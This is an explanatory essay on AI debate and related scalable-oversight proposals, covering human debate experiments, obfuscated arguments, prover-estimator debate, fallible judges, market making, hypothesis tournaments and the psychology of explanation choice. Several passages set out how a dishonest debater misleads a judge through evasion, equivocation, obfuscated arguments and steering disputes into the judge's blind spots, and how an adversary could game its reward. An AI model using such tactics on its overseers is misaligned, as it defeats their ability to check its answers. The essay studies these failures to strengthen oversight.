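In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Irving tried the game with people in every role. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing problems. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

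The early debates were free-form and did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater who faced an awkward question could ignore it, pretend not to understand it or ask a new one. The judge soon lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also did well when they got to set up the problem. They would break it down in a misleading way and then make a series of claims that were each true. The honest debater then had to attack the set-up, which was much harder than catching a false statement.

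So the team added structure. Both debaters wrote an answer with supporting claims at the same time, then objected to each other's claims. Each later round dealt with a single claim from the round before and the objection to it, and the judge decided only who had won the last round. This made evasion harder, but it exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In one physics debate, the dishonest debater's argument relied on "the iceberg" including the air inside it at one step and excluding the air at another. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater couldn't explain this within the word limit or before the judge lost patience.

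The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and quote the answer to the judge. The copy didn't know which step was under attack, so the opponent had to stick to one meaning or be caught using two. An AI system can be copied like this, but the human debaters had to approximate this by going back to an earlier point and replaying the debate from there. In theory, cross-examination takes debate beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

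Under the rules, the judge also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge who caught one debater lying could therefore declare the other the winner, and could accept as true anything both debaters agreed on. Spotting a lie is easier than weighing two long arguments. The team argued that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this assumption, good debaters will be honest, and how the judge treats two liars won't matter. That treatment may still matter early in training, when both debaters lie and the judge gives no reward for lying a little less.

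They couldn't solve the next problem. Barnes, playing both sides of a question about two water pipes, used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts water farther than the other. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described how a liar exploits this. When the honest debater says there is a flaw somewhere in the argument, the liar answers that an opponent who really knew of a flaw would point to it.

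This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. The prime game works because Bob always knows which half is false. If he has to guess, he will find the one flaw in a 1,024-step argument only by guessing right ten times in a row, which happens about once in a thousand debates. Telling the judge to distrust any argument too complicated to check doesn't solve the problem, because many true answers also have complicated arguments. The premise from 2018 fails here even though the judge has made no mistake about any step.

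### Prover–estimator debate

One option is to make debaters write out the entire argument in a form a person could check. For a software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up most of what made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the narrowing of the debate but change who has to find the flaw.

In this game, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

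Suppose Alice supports the disk explanation with forty subclaims about how various programs interact overnight. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess which one to attack, but now he can give each one a 90 percent probability of being true. If the conclusion needs all forty and they are independent, its probability is then about 1.5 percent. Alice has to show that one of his figures is unreasonable without knowing which subclaim is false.

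Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the true ones, using little more computation than she does. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even when her argument is obfuscated. An honest Alice can always win too, but only under further conditions. Irving stresses that she must actually know how to answer the claims she makes. Her argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion much.

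An argument that needs a hundred independent steps fails this test. If each step is 99.9 percent certain, the conclusion is 90 percent certain, but at 99 percent per step it drops to 37 percent, and Alice will have trouble proving that a step is 99.9 rather than 99 percent certain. An argument that needs any three of five independent pieces of evidence is much less sensitive to small changes in certainty. Lowering each piece from 80 to 75 percent lowers the conclusion from 94 to 90 percent. For the outage, this favours a case built on several separate signs of a full disk over one long causal chain.

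The game rejects a true answer if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from false ones, and because people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements. The protocol's usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which is still unknown. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error. Irving, who is also an author, still told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

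Throughout the proof, the human's answers to the final small questions count as the truth.

### When the judge is wrong

People who want to use debate in practice know that this is a large assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists "good human input" among the conditions that would have to hold for debate to reward AI systems for the behaviour their designers want.

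In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving tried to weaken that condition. Asking the judge again corrects random errors, but if the judge is systematically wrong about a question, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving therefore assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones.

His protocol gives this allowance to Bob, who is trying to refute Alice. Bob chooses up to a fraction ε of the questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument would have survived whichever mistakes the judge actually makes. Irving states that with unlimited debaters, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists. In the outage, Alice will lose if her case depends entirely on whether the backup file is there, because Bob can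 rewrite that one answer. She also needs other evidence, such as the error records or the fact that the site recovered when somebody deleted old files.

She may need far more than that. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, considered a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can rewrite every relevant one and stay within his allowance. In the manager's case, if ε is one in a thousand and the questions cover tens of thousands of outages, everything relevant to this outage may fit within the allowance, in which case Alice can't win however good her evidence is.

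The judge's accuracy therefore depends on which questions one counts. Irving expects the questions that trained debaters would put to the judge to be very different from the ones people normally face. Suppose the manager is wrong about only 1 percent of ordinary questions, all of them about events that happened shortly after an update. A debater who learns to steer every dispute into that 1 percent will face a manager who is always wrong. Researchers can watch debaters to find out which questions they raise, but that doesn't show how many of those questions the judge gets right.

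In practice, Bob's list of questions would also be far too long to write down, so Irving borrows the copying trick from cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. As each question comes up, Cliff says whether to reject it and is then reset so that he can't adapt to the debate. Sampling other questions shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff must still work out in advance which of the judge's answers to distrust, and Irving does not know how to avoid that.

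Dai's other objection was that nobody can measure ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no answer key to check the judge's answers against. Irving replied that more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, sometimes produce better answers. Comparing these with the judge's answers gives some idea of ε, provided one knows which questions to sample. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

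The first reply is better, but it can reveal only the mistakes that extra effort corrects. If the expert team shares the manager's prejudice about updates, the comparison will show perfect agreement. The second reply finds the largest error rate that developers have the resources to guard against, but it doesn't measure the judge's real error rate, which may be higher.

Replacing the judge with a jury runs into the same difficulty, because a majority vote removes independent mistakes but not shared ones. Training debaters to win rewards them for finding questions that most jurors get wrong. A larger jury makes those questions easier to exploit, because the few jurors who see the point are more reliably outvoted. Jurors with different training or backgrounds help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

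### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they must look at. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no entries) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The count includes bits of both the question and the transcript.

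Suppose Alice and Bob debate a question that a circuit of 1,048,576 logic gates could answer, where each gate turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits, then looks up Alice's entry for its output and the values of its two inputs, which takes three more. The judge can therefore decide the debate by reading 23 bits. In general, a circuit of *s* gates requires the judge to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

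It is hard to manage with many fewer bits, because each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places the judge might look next. A verdict based on 19 bits therefore can't depend on a million different bits of the question. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues extends the result to every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a few bits.

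This theorem assumes that the judge is a machine that never misreads anything and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A person who misread each bit 1 percent of the time would read all 23 bits correctly in only about 79 percent of debates. Reading each bit twice would correct most of these errors. Rereading wouldn't help with a question such as whether an engineer's account is believable, because the person may reach the same wrong answer again.

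When the judge reads less, each judgement also matters more. In the circuit debate, the judgement on a single gate decides the outcome. In Irving's protocol for a fallible judge, Alice wins by having enough other evidence even if some of the judge's answers are lost. A debate that takes as little of the judge's time as possible leaves little extra evidence, so a designer worried about blind spots would probably have to use more of the judge's time.

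### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). They began by taking turns stating beliefs, while the listener used the height of his hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of AI systems much more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

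There are several reasons to be pessimistic about the human judge in AI debate. The debaters choose which questions the judge answers, and a system that understands people better than they understand themselves could find the questions they reliably get wrong. Nobody can check how accurate the judge is on the questions where people most need an AI's help. A protocol that tolerates some mistakes by the judge still needs a limit on how many there are, and the protocol can't establish that limit itself.

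The best argument for debate is that the judge may only have to settle a much smaller question than the one being debated. For example, a manager who can't read code can still see whether a file exists. People can also find many of debate's failures before superhuman systems arrive, as Barnes and her colleagues did with physics puzzles, and then change the rules. Cross-examination dealt with much of the ambiguity, and prover–estimator debate deals with obfuscation when the arguments are stable.

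Irving doesn't think the problem is solved. He told 80,000 Hours that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale, and that AI companies' mixture of methods could work, but there is no strong argument that it will. He said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can keep going for dozens or hundreds of points, so today's experiments don't show what a long debate between much stronger systems would be like. Irving has also written that the experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments were too small to detect the problem. He hopes for more debates with human participants, and for sets of questions designed to provoke the problem.

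## Finding further alternatives when judges are undecided

A debate normally ends with a winner, but the operations manager may hear both sides of the argument about the outage and still not know whether to undo the update or buy storage. In the basic loop, an undecided verdict always starts a search for another explanation. That is the right response if both explanations are poor, but it wastes time if they are equally good. If the manager did not follow the argument, adding a third explanation is unlikely to make it clearer.

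### What an undecided verdict can mean

The best next step depends on why the judge can't choose:

| Why there is no verdict | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations are good | One engineer says backups filled the disk and another says log files did, and both fit the records | Accept the tie |
| Both explanations are bad | Neither the update nor the disk explains why the site came back by itself at four | Look for a new alternative |
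| The judge lacks information | The manager doesn't know whether the backup program ran that night | Hear more argument, or get the missing fact |
| The judges disagree | Two managers are sure it was the update and two are sure it was the disk | Add judges |

A tie is harmless if both explanations lead to the same decision. If the tie is between backups and log files, the manager can buy more storage without knowing which was to blame. The update and the disk need different repairs, so a tie between them leaves the manager unable to choose one. A couple of follow-up questions would distinguish most of these cases, such as whether both explanations leave some fact unexplained, and which missing fact would settle the matter. Michael and colleagues dealt with missing information by letting their judges decide when to end a debate.

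Many comparison systems don't record whether undecided judges think both options are good or both are bad. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) generate eight solutions to a problem and have LLM judges compare them in pairs. The judges can answer "no preference", because both solutions may be right or both wrong. If the votes are tied, one of the two advances at random. This does no harm if both are right, but if both are wrong, a wrong solution advances. If all eight are wrong, only generating another solution could help.

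*Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether AI systems can recover research ideas from bibliographies. Two LLM judges compare each pair of hypotheses twice, once in each order, and a 2–2 result counts as a draw. A draw can mean that each judge chose a different hypothesis in both orders, or that both judges chose whichever hypothesis came first. The system logs which judges' choices change with the order, but the draw earns the same points in both cases. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which ranks economics papers, also records a tie when its LLM judge's choice changes with the order.

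Adding judges after an even split helps less than one might expect. Suppose four managers, each right 70 percent of the time and independent of the others, split 2–2. Their votes cancel out, so a fifth manager would decide the question with only 70 percent accuracy. Adding three managers instead of one would raise this to 78 percent. If the original four split because two care most about simplicity and the others about fit, a larger panel may well split the same way.

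### Counterproposals

In Christiano's early designs for supervising AI systems, the system proposes an action, and a critic reviews it and may make a counterproposal, whether or not the judge is undecided. The judge then adjusts the original's rating according to how good the counterproposal is. If the system blames a software update for a failure, for example, the critic can suggest that a full disk caused it. A manager who found the first explanation unconvincing but couldn't say why then has another to compare it with.

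Christiano later replaced this with the comparison game, in which one learning system can play both parts and neither part has to move second. A tie scores 0 for both sides, so a system can gain only by finding an explanation the judge prefers. The incentive to search therefore lasts as long as the judge is undecided. But a tie between two excellent explanations scores the same as a tie between two terrible ones, so the score doesn't show whether further search is worthwhile.

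If the critic has no counterproposal, the manager learns only that this critic could not find a better explanation, or did not want to.

### Market making

A judge who lacks information needs more argument, and the difficulty is knowing when there has been enough. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed going on until no further argument would change the judge's mind. Two AI models take part, called the market and the adversary:

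1. The market forecasts what the judge will answer at the end. It might give a 40 percent chance that the manager will blame the disk.
2. The adversary sees the forecast and gives the argument that it expects to move it furthest.
3. The market takes the argument into account and makes a new forecast.
4. They repeat this until the forecast stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
5. The judge reads the arguments and answers. Training rewards the market for forecasts close to that answer, and the adversary for each change in the forecast.

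After training, the developers throw away the adversary and put their questions to the market.

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay one dollar if a claim turns out to be true. If the forecast is 40 percent, a share in "the manager will blame the disk" costs 40 cents. A trader with an argument that will raise the forecast to 70 percent can buy at 40 cents, and the share will then be worth 70. A trader whose argument will lower the forecast to 10 percent can buy the opposite share at 60 cents, and it will rise to 90. A stable price therefore suggests that no such argument is left. Hubinger thinks this price approximates what the judge would believe after hearing every possible argument.

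This method distinguishes two kinds of indecision. If the forecast starts at 50 percent and moves to 90, the manager only needed to hear more arguments. If it settles at 50, more argument won't help, and the company should look for new evidence or a new explanation. The method can also supply the new explanation. For open questions, the market forecasts a probability for every answer the judge might give, so the adversary can earn its reward by introducing the faulty network switch. Hubinger regards this as an advantage over debate, in which the judge hears only the two positions the debaters chose.

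The adversary must care only about the current step, because one that cared about its total reward could release information in small pieces, or push the manager towards the disk and back, and collect a reward each time. Hubinger also accepts that the judge may settle on a false answer if the false arguments are more convincing than the true ones.

The judge's workload is another problem. A commenter on the post points out that a debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, while here the judge must draw the right conclusion from all the arguments. Suppose the manager has to estimate how many of 1,000 log entries record errors, can check one entry at a time, and assumes that half of the unchecked entries record errors. Each entry the adversary reveals moves the estimate by half an entry, so the estimate keeps moving until the manager has checked all 1,000. Hubinger's answer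 was to let the judge rely on the market's own forecasts for smaller parts of the question. That works for counting, where the parts are in fact smaller, but it may not work for looser arguments, where two claims might each depend on the other.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a version without a human judge. One language model gave the probability that a claim was true, and the same model, in the role of trader, argued for changing it. The exchange stopped when the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another, or after ten judgements. On five sets of questions with known answers, the Qwen models' final judgements were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first ones. The average change for OpenAI's models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7, and one, gpt-oss-20b, got worse on four of the five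 sets. The stopping rule doesn't guarantee a decision either, since a model that answers 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 meets it despite having changed sides.

### Hypothesis tournaments

Tournaments keep many explanations in play at once. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system that takes a scientist's research goal and works as follows:

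1. It generates hypotheses from the literature and from simulated debates between experts.
2. It reviews them and filters out those with obvious flaws.
3. An LLM judge compares hypotheses in pairs. The leading ones get a simulated debate of several turns, and the rest get a single quick comparison.
4. The results change each hypothesis's Elo rating, a score originally devised for chess players. Newcomers start at 1,200. By the usual chess formula, a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat a newcomer about 76 percent of the time.
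5. The system makes new hypotheses by combining the best parts of several winners, simplifying them, or deliberately moving away from them. These enter the tournament too.

A new hypothesis joins the tournament without replacing the one it came from, so a bad "improvement" can't eliminate a good original. A hypothesis that loses one match by mistake can also recover in the next, which isn't possible in the outage loop.

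The judge in step 3 was Google's Gemini 2.0. Across 203 research goals, Elo ratings rose the longer the system ran, but Gottweis and colleagues caution that these ratings aren't based on an independent ground truth. The rise shows that the LLM judge rated the later hypotheses higher. They found firmer evidence on graduate-level science questions with known answers, where a round of refinement raised precision from 70.9 to 75.4 percent.

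Experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other AI systems on 11 research goals without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Four systems ranked at random would average 2.5, so the preference is very slight and, with only 11 goals, could easily be chance. Laboratory tests were more encouraging. Experts chose five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's thirty top-ranked suggestions for treating a type of leukaemia, and three of them inhibited the growth of cancer cells. Of three more novel candidates, one clearly worked. But the laboratory tested only suggestions that both the tournament and the experts had favoured, so the results don't show how well the LLM judge separated good hypotheses from bad ones.

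*CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system for biology that checks its hypotheses against data as it works. The system keeps a record of competing candidates, ranks them, and reviews each new result before letting it change the ranking. New evidence can also lead it to re-evaluate old candidates that it has not rewritten. In a study of tears in the aorta, it withdrew one of its claims after the evidence failed to support it. An undecided judge could also check the hypotheses against data, because a test may quickly settle a question that argument alone could leave open indefinitely.

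An LLM's rankings seem to match those of experts more closely in some fields than in others. *Before the Action* (2026) had experts and an LLM separately compare 1,500 pairs of hypotheses written by AI models, then ranked the models by each set of results. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 overall and 0.97 for financial analysis, but only 0.53 for biomedicine. Without ties, 0.53 means that the experts and the LLM agreed on the order of about 77 percent of the pairs of models. Most tests of Co-Scientist have been in biomedicine.

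### The best of a bad lot

A tournament can find the best explanation entered, but all of the entries may be false. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this objection in 1989 against inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever explanation accounts best for the evidence. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, argued in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that we can choose only among the explanations we have come up with. Believing the winner therefore also requires assuming that the truth is among them.

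Two cases from astronomy show that searching for a further explanation can succeed or fail. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) recounts how John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier, unwilling to give up such a successful theory, each suggested that there was an unknown eighth planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. In 1859, Leverrier explained a similar oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan, which was a good explanation by the standards of the day but false. The correct explanation required Einstein's general relativity, which nobody could have proposed at the time.

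An obvious remedy is to add "none of the above" to the list, which guarantees that one option is true. But "none of the above" doesn't explain anything. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* gives the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "There was a break-in" explains all of this, and "there was no break-in" explains none of it. Any other explanation of the mess would also do better than its own negation, so the comparison is no evidence that there was a break-in.

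Assigning a probability to "none of the above" is more useful than treating it as another competing explanation. Suppose the manager thinks the disk is three times as likely as the update to be the cause, but also sees a 40 percent chance that the cause was something else. The probability that the disk was the cause is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent, so the disk explanation is more likely wrong than right even though it is much more likely than the update.

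Other philosophers limit what can be inferred from an explanation being the best available. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton required the best explanation also to be good enough in itself, which would let the manager reject both the update and the disk. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers concluded only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. This suits the outage loop, where the current explanation is only the best so far, but it doesn't tell the manager whether to spend money on it. *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) allows the inference only to somebody with justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. In practice, the manager would have to go through the usual causes of outages before believing any of them.

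Some defenders think the rule needs no repair. Jonah Schupbach argued that a form of inference should be judged by how well it handles its inputs, even if all of them are false. Dellsén rejects this reply, and it wouldn't matter for an oversight method even if it were right, because a company that acts on a false explanation gains nothing from having reasoned correctly.

Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, notes that the objection relies on the true explanation being more likely to lie outside the list than on it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that history supports this assumption for fundamental science, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that later generations accepted. He concluded that human minds are "not well-suited to exhausting" the possibilities.

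Chakravartty (2007) replies in *What you don't know can't hurt you* that a selective realist, who believes only some parts of a successful theory, can probably escape the problem. Others point out that a scientific community may think of alternatives that each of its members missed. Mizrahi objects that if unconceived alternatives should stop us from believing our theories, then unconceived objections should stop Stanford's supporters from believing him. The problem is in any case less serious for server outages than for fundamental physics, because engineers have seen thousands of outages and someone has already listed most of the causes.

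Experiments that always include the right answer can't show whether people would notice a bad lot, in which every explanation is wrong. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), people compared two AI-written explanations for different answers to a question about cause and effect. They picked the one with the correct answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases. One of the two answers was always correct, but the operations manager has no guarantee that the right explanation is among those being considered.

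### How people respond to missing and competing options

People are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems", to which people assigned 7.8 percent. Other participants saw the diagram without three of the named branches, whose share should have moved to "all other problems". Based on the answers to the full diagram, that would have raised it to 46.8 percent, but people gave it 14.0 percent. When a different three branches were removed, people gave it 22.7 percent instead of 61.1 percent. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

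The experiment compares people's estimates with other people's estimates rather than with real breakdown statistics, so it measures consistency. But the effect is large, and it is relevant to the 40 percent that the manager reserved for "something else". A manager who has heard only about the update and the disk will probably reserve too little.

Hearing another explanation can help even if it is the wrong one. People who explain how something could happen tend to overestimate its chances afterwards. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, ran three experiments in which participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes and then judged how likely various outcomes were. Explaining two reduced the bias, provided the second was plausible. It did not have to be the opposite of the first, because explaining it led people to think of further possibilities. A critic who suggests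 that the network switch failed may therefore improve the manager's judgement of the disk even if the switch was working, whereas a far-fetched suggestion would probably do little. However, the participants were judging how things might turn out, not choosing between explanations of something that had already happened.

Being undecided also makes people want more options, for reasons that have little to do with whether better ones exist. In *Choice Under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) offered students a choice between two apartments. The students could also keep searching, at the risk of losing one or both. Some saw a $290-a-month apartment 25 minutes from campus and a $350 one 7 minutes away. For others, the second apartment cost $330 and was also 25 minutes away, which made the choice easy. Other participants faced similar choices between gambles and could pay to add another. On average,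 people asked for a further option 64 percent of the time when the choice was hard and 40 percent when it was easy.

This is odd, because the $290 apartment was available in both cases. The best option for the students with the hard choice was at least as good, so they had, if anything, less to gain from searching. In another problem, 34 percent of people said they would wait before buying when one CD player was on sale at a bargain price, and 46 percent when two different ones were. Adding an attractive alternative can make people less willing to decide. If explanations work the same way, a manager torn between the update and the disk will tend to ask for a third theory because the choice is uncomfortable, even if both theories are good. However, the people in these problems were choosing what to buy or rent, and such choices have no true answer to find.

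### When to stop

Every further comparison is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each one keeps the better explanation with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the best explanation is already in place. It survives five challenges with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so two times out of three, five rounds of well-meant criticism will replace the best explanation with a worse one. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping it, each comparison would have to be right about 98 percent of the time.

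Stopping early can also leave a wrong explanation in place. Suppose the current explanation is wrong, and each new challenge has a 30 percent chance of bringing up the right one. If the judge picks the right explanation over a wrong one 80 percent of the time, each challenge has a 24 percent chance of correcting the error. Five challenges would miss the right explanation in a quarter of cases, and getting that below 5 percent would take eleven. But an explanation that was right from the start would survive eleven challenges only 9 percent of the time.

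One way to balance these risks is to ask whether the next challenge is more likely to help than to harm. Let *c* be the probability that the current explanation is right, and *q* the probability that the next challenger is right if the current one is wrong. Another comparison corrects a mistake with probability 0.8(1 − *c*)*q* and creates one with probability 0.2*c*. It is worth making only if

q > c / (4(1 − c))

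If a manager is 50 percent sure that the disk is the cause, another suggestion is worth hearing only if it would have more than a 25 percent chance of being right if the disk were not the cause. At 67 percent, that threshold rises to 50 percent. At 80 percent or above, no other suggestion is worth hearing unless the judging improves. People may apply such a rule badly, since the fault-tree experiment suggests that they underestimate 1 − *c*, the chance that the answer is still missing.

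Better judging is often the easier solution. If three independent judges with 80 percent accuracy vote on each challenge, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, and the best explanation survives five challenges 58 percent of the time, instead of 33 percent with one judge. Requiring a challenger to win twice in a row raises the survival rate to 82 percent if the verdicts are independent, but a challenger that is actually better then succeeds only 64 percent of the time. Neither method helps if the judge is a manager who always blames the update.

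The order of the comparisons matters as well. Choosing among eight explanations takes seven comparisons, whether each new explanation is compared with the current one in sequence or all eight are entered in a knockout tournament. Suppose the best explanation wins each comparison 80 percent of the time. In a knockout, it has to win three comparisons, which happens 51 percent of the time. In a sequence, it has to win seven if it comes first (21 percent) but only one if it comes last (80 percent), and its average chance over all positions is 42 percent. Newer explanations therefore have an unearned advantage in a sequence. A company that can wait should collect several alternatives before comparing them.

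Existing systems use simpler rules. In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), an LLM repeatedly revises an answer and judges whether the revision is better. The process ends at the first revision that isn't better, or after ten rounds, and in one comparison it took 3.4 rounds on average. A revision of about the same quality therefore ends the process, whereas in the outage loop a tie prompts a search for further alternatives. Stopping at a tie is reasonable when polishing an answer that is already acceptable, but if both versions are wrong, the process stops just when another alternative is needed.

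The 80 and 30 percent in these calculations are illustrative, because nobody seems to have tested the full loop with human judges. Existing tests cover only parts of it. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 human experts on pairs of research ideas, counting each tie as half a vote for each side, but it used the votes to rank the AI systems that produced the ideas, not to start a search for better ideas. Co-Scientist does search for better ideas, but its judge is an LLM. A test of the full loop could use past outages with known causes, leave the true cause off the initial list, and record how often people ask for another explanation, whether they recognise the true one when it appears, and whether they still hold it after five challenges.

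## Psychology experiments on which explanations people prefer

Even when someone has proposed the true explanation of the outage, the manager may prefer a false one because it is simpler, sounds more technical or fits what the manager already thinks about updates. Psychologists study such preferences by writing explanations that fit the same facts but differ in one feature, then asking people which is more satisfying or more likely. The explanations are usually a sentence or two long and often concern aliens or magic spells, so that participants can't rely on what they already know. This makes it easier to tell why people chose as they did. But unlike a manager who has listened to an hour of argument, the participants hear no critics and have little information to weigh.

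Many of these experiments also have no correct answer, because a person can find a false explanation satisfying. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses how to choose between rival explanations of what happens inside a neural network. It distinguishes explanatory values, the features scientists prize in an explanation, from explanatory virtues, the features that make it more likely to be true. Experiments on preferences measure values. Deciding whether a value is also a virtue takes a separate argument, and the answer can change from case to case.

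### Simplicity

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine being doctors on a planet of 750 aliens. One alien has two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots, so the alien might have Tritchet's alone or both of the other diseases. In the first experiment, which had 48 participants, 96 percent of those who faced this choice picked the single disease.

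This reasoning is sound if the diseases are about equally common. If each affects 50 of the 750 aliens, an alien has a 1 in 15 chance of having Tritchet's syndrome and a 1 in 225 chance of having both of the others, so the single disease is fifteen times as likely as the pair.

In the second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. The numbers varied from student to student, and for most of them two diseases were more likely than one. Even so, 71 percent chose the single disease. Fewer students chose it as it became less likely, but two diseases had to be about four times as probable as one before half the students would choose the two-disease explanation. With so few students, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 6.

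The table compares people who choose in proportion to the probabilities with people who also give the single disease a fourfold advantage:

| Likelihood of one disease compared with two | Share choosing one disease, no bias | Share choosing one disease, fourfold bias |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94% | 98% |
| Equally likely | 50% | 80% |
| Half as likely | 33% | 67% |
| One tenth as likely | 9% | 29% |

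In the last of these conditions, more than a third of the students actually chose the single disease.

The bias doesn't reduce accuracy when the simple explanation is the likelier one. But when a two-disease explanation is twice as likely as a one-disease explanation, and exactly one of them is true, a person who always picks the likelier explanation is right 67 percent of the time. People with the fourfold bias would be right only 44 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

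Participants seem to have used simplicity as a clue to probability. About half of all participants said they had chosen the more probable explanation, whichever one they had picked. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain their choices. Lombrozo also gave the students a problem that required them to calculate the chance of two things happening together, and the 69 percent who solved it were hardly more likely than the others to choose two diseases.

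People can give up the simple explanation when the numbers are clear enough. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, they could overcome their preference for it when the probabilities clearly favoured two diseases. In an earlier study by Lagnado, 20 computer science students were shown the chance of having both diseases, so they didn't have to work it out, and they mostly followed it. An engineer who thinks two small faults together brought the site down should therefore tell the manager how often they occur together, not only how often each occurs.

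The choice can also change how people remember the evidence. Instead of reading the totals, the 108 students in the third experiment watched screens of aliens taking medical tests. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate afterwards how common its cause was. This would give the current explanation an advantage in the outage loop, because a manager who had blamed the update might later remember more bad updates than there had been.

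The ten-to-one odds against the simple explanation in the most extreme condition are too low, because they include aliens who have other diseases as well as Tritchet's syndrome. In that condition, 610 of the 750 aliens have Morad's disease and 620 have a Humel infection, so very few have neither. An alien is about 290 times as likely to have those two diseases without Tritchet's as to have Tritchet's alone. People who hear "it was Tritchet's" may not consider how unlikely it is that the alien has neither of the other two diseases. In a Neuroscience News article, Vrantsidis, a psychologist who studied simplicity with Lombrozo, similarly recommends considering causes that an explanation leaves out.

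In the alien problem, both explanations account for the symptoms perfectly, so only their prior probabilities matter. Real explanations also differ in fit. As Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, note, simple explanations generally have higher prior probability but often account for the data less well. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one explanation / probability under the other)

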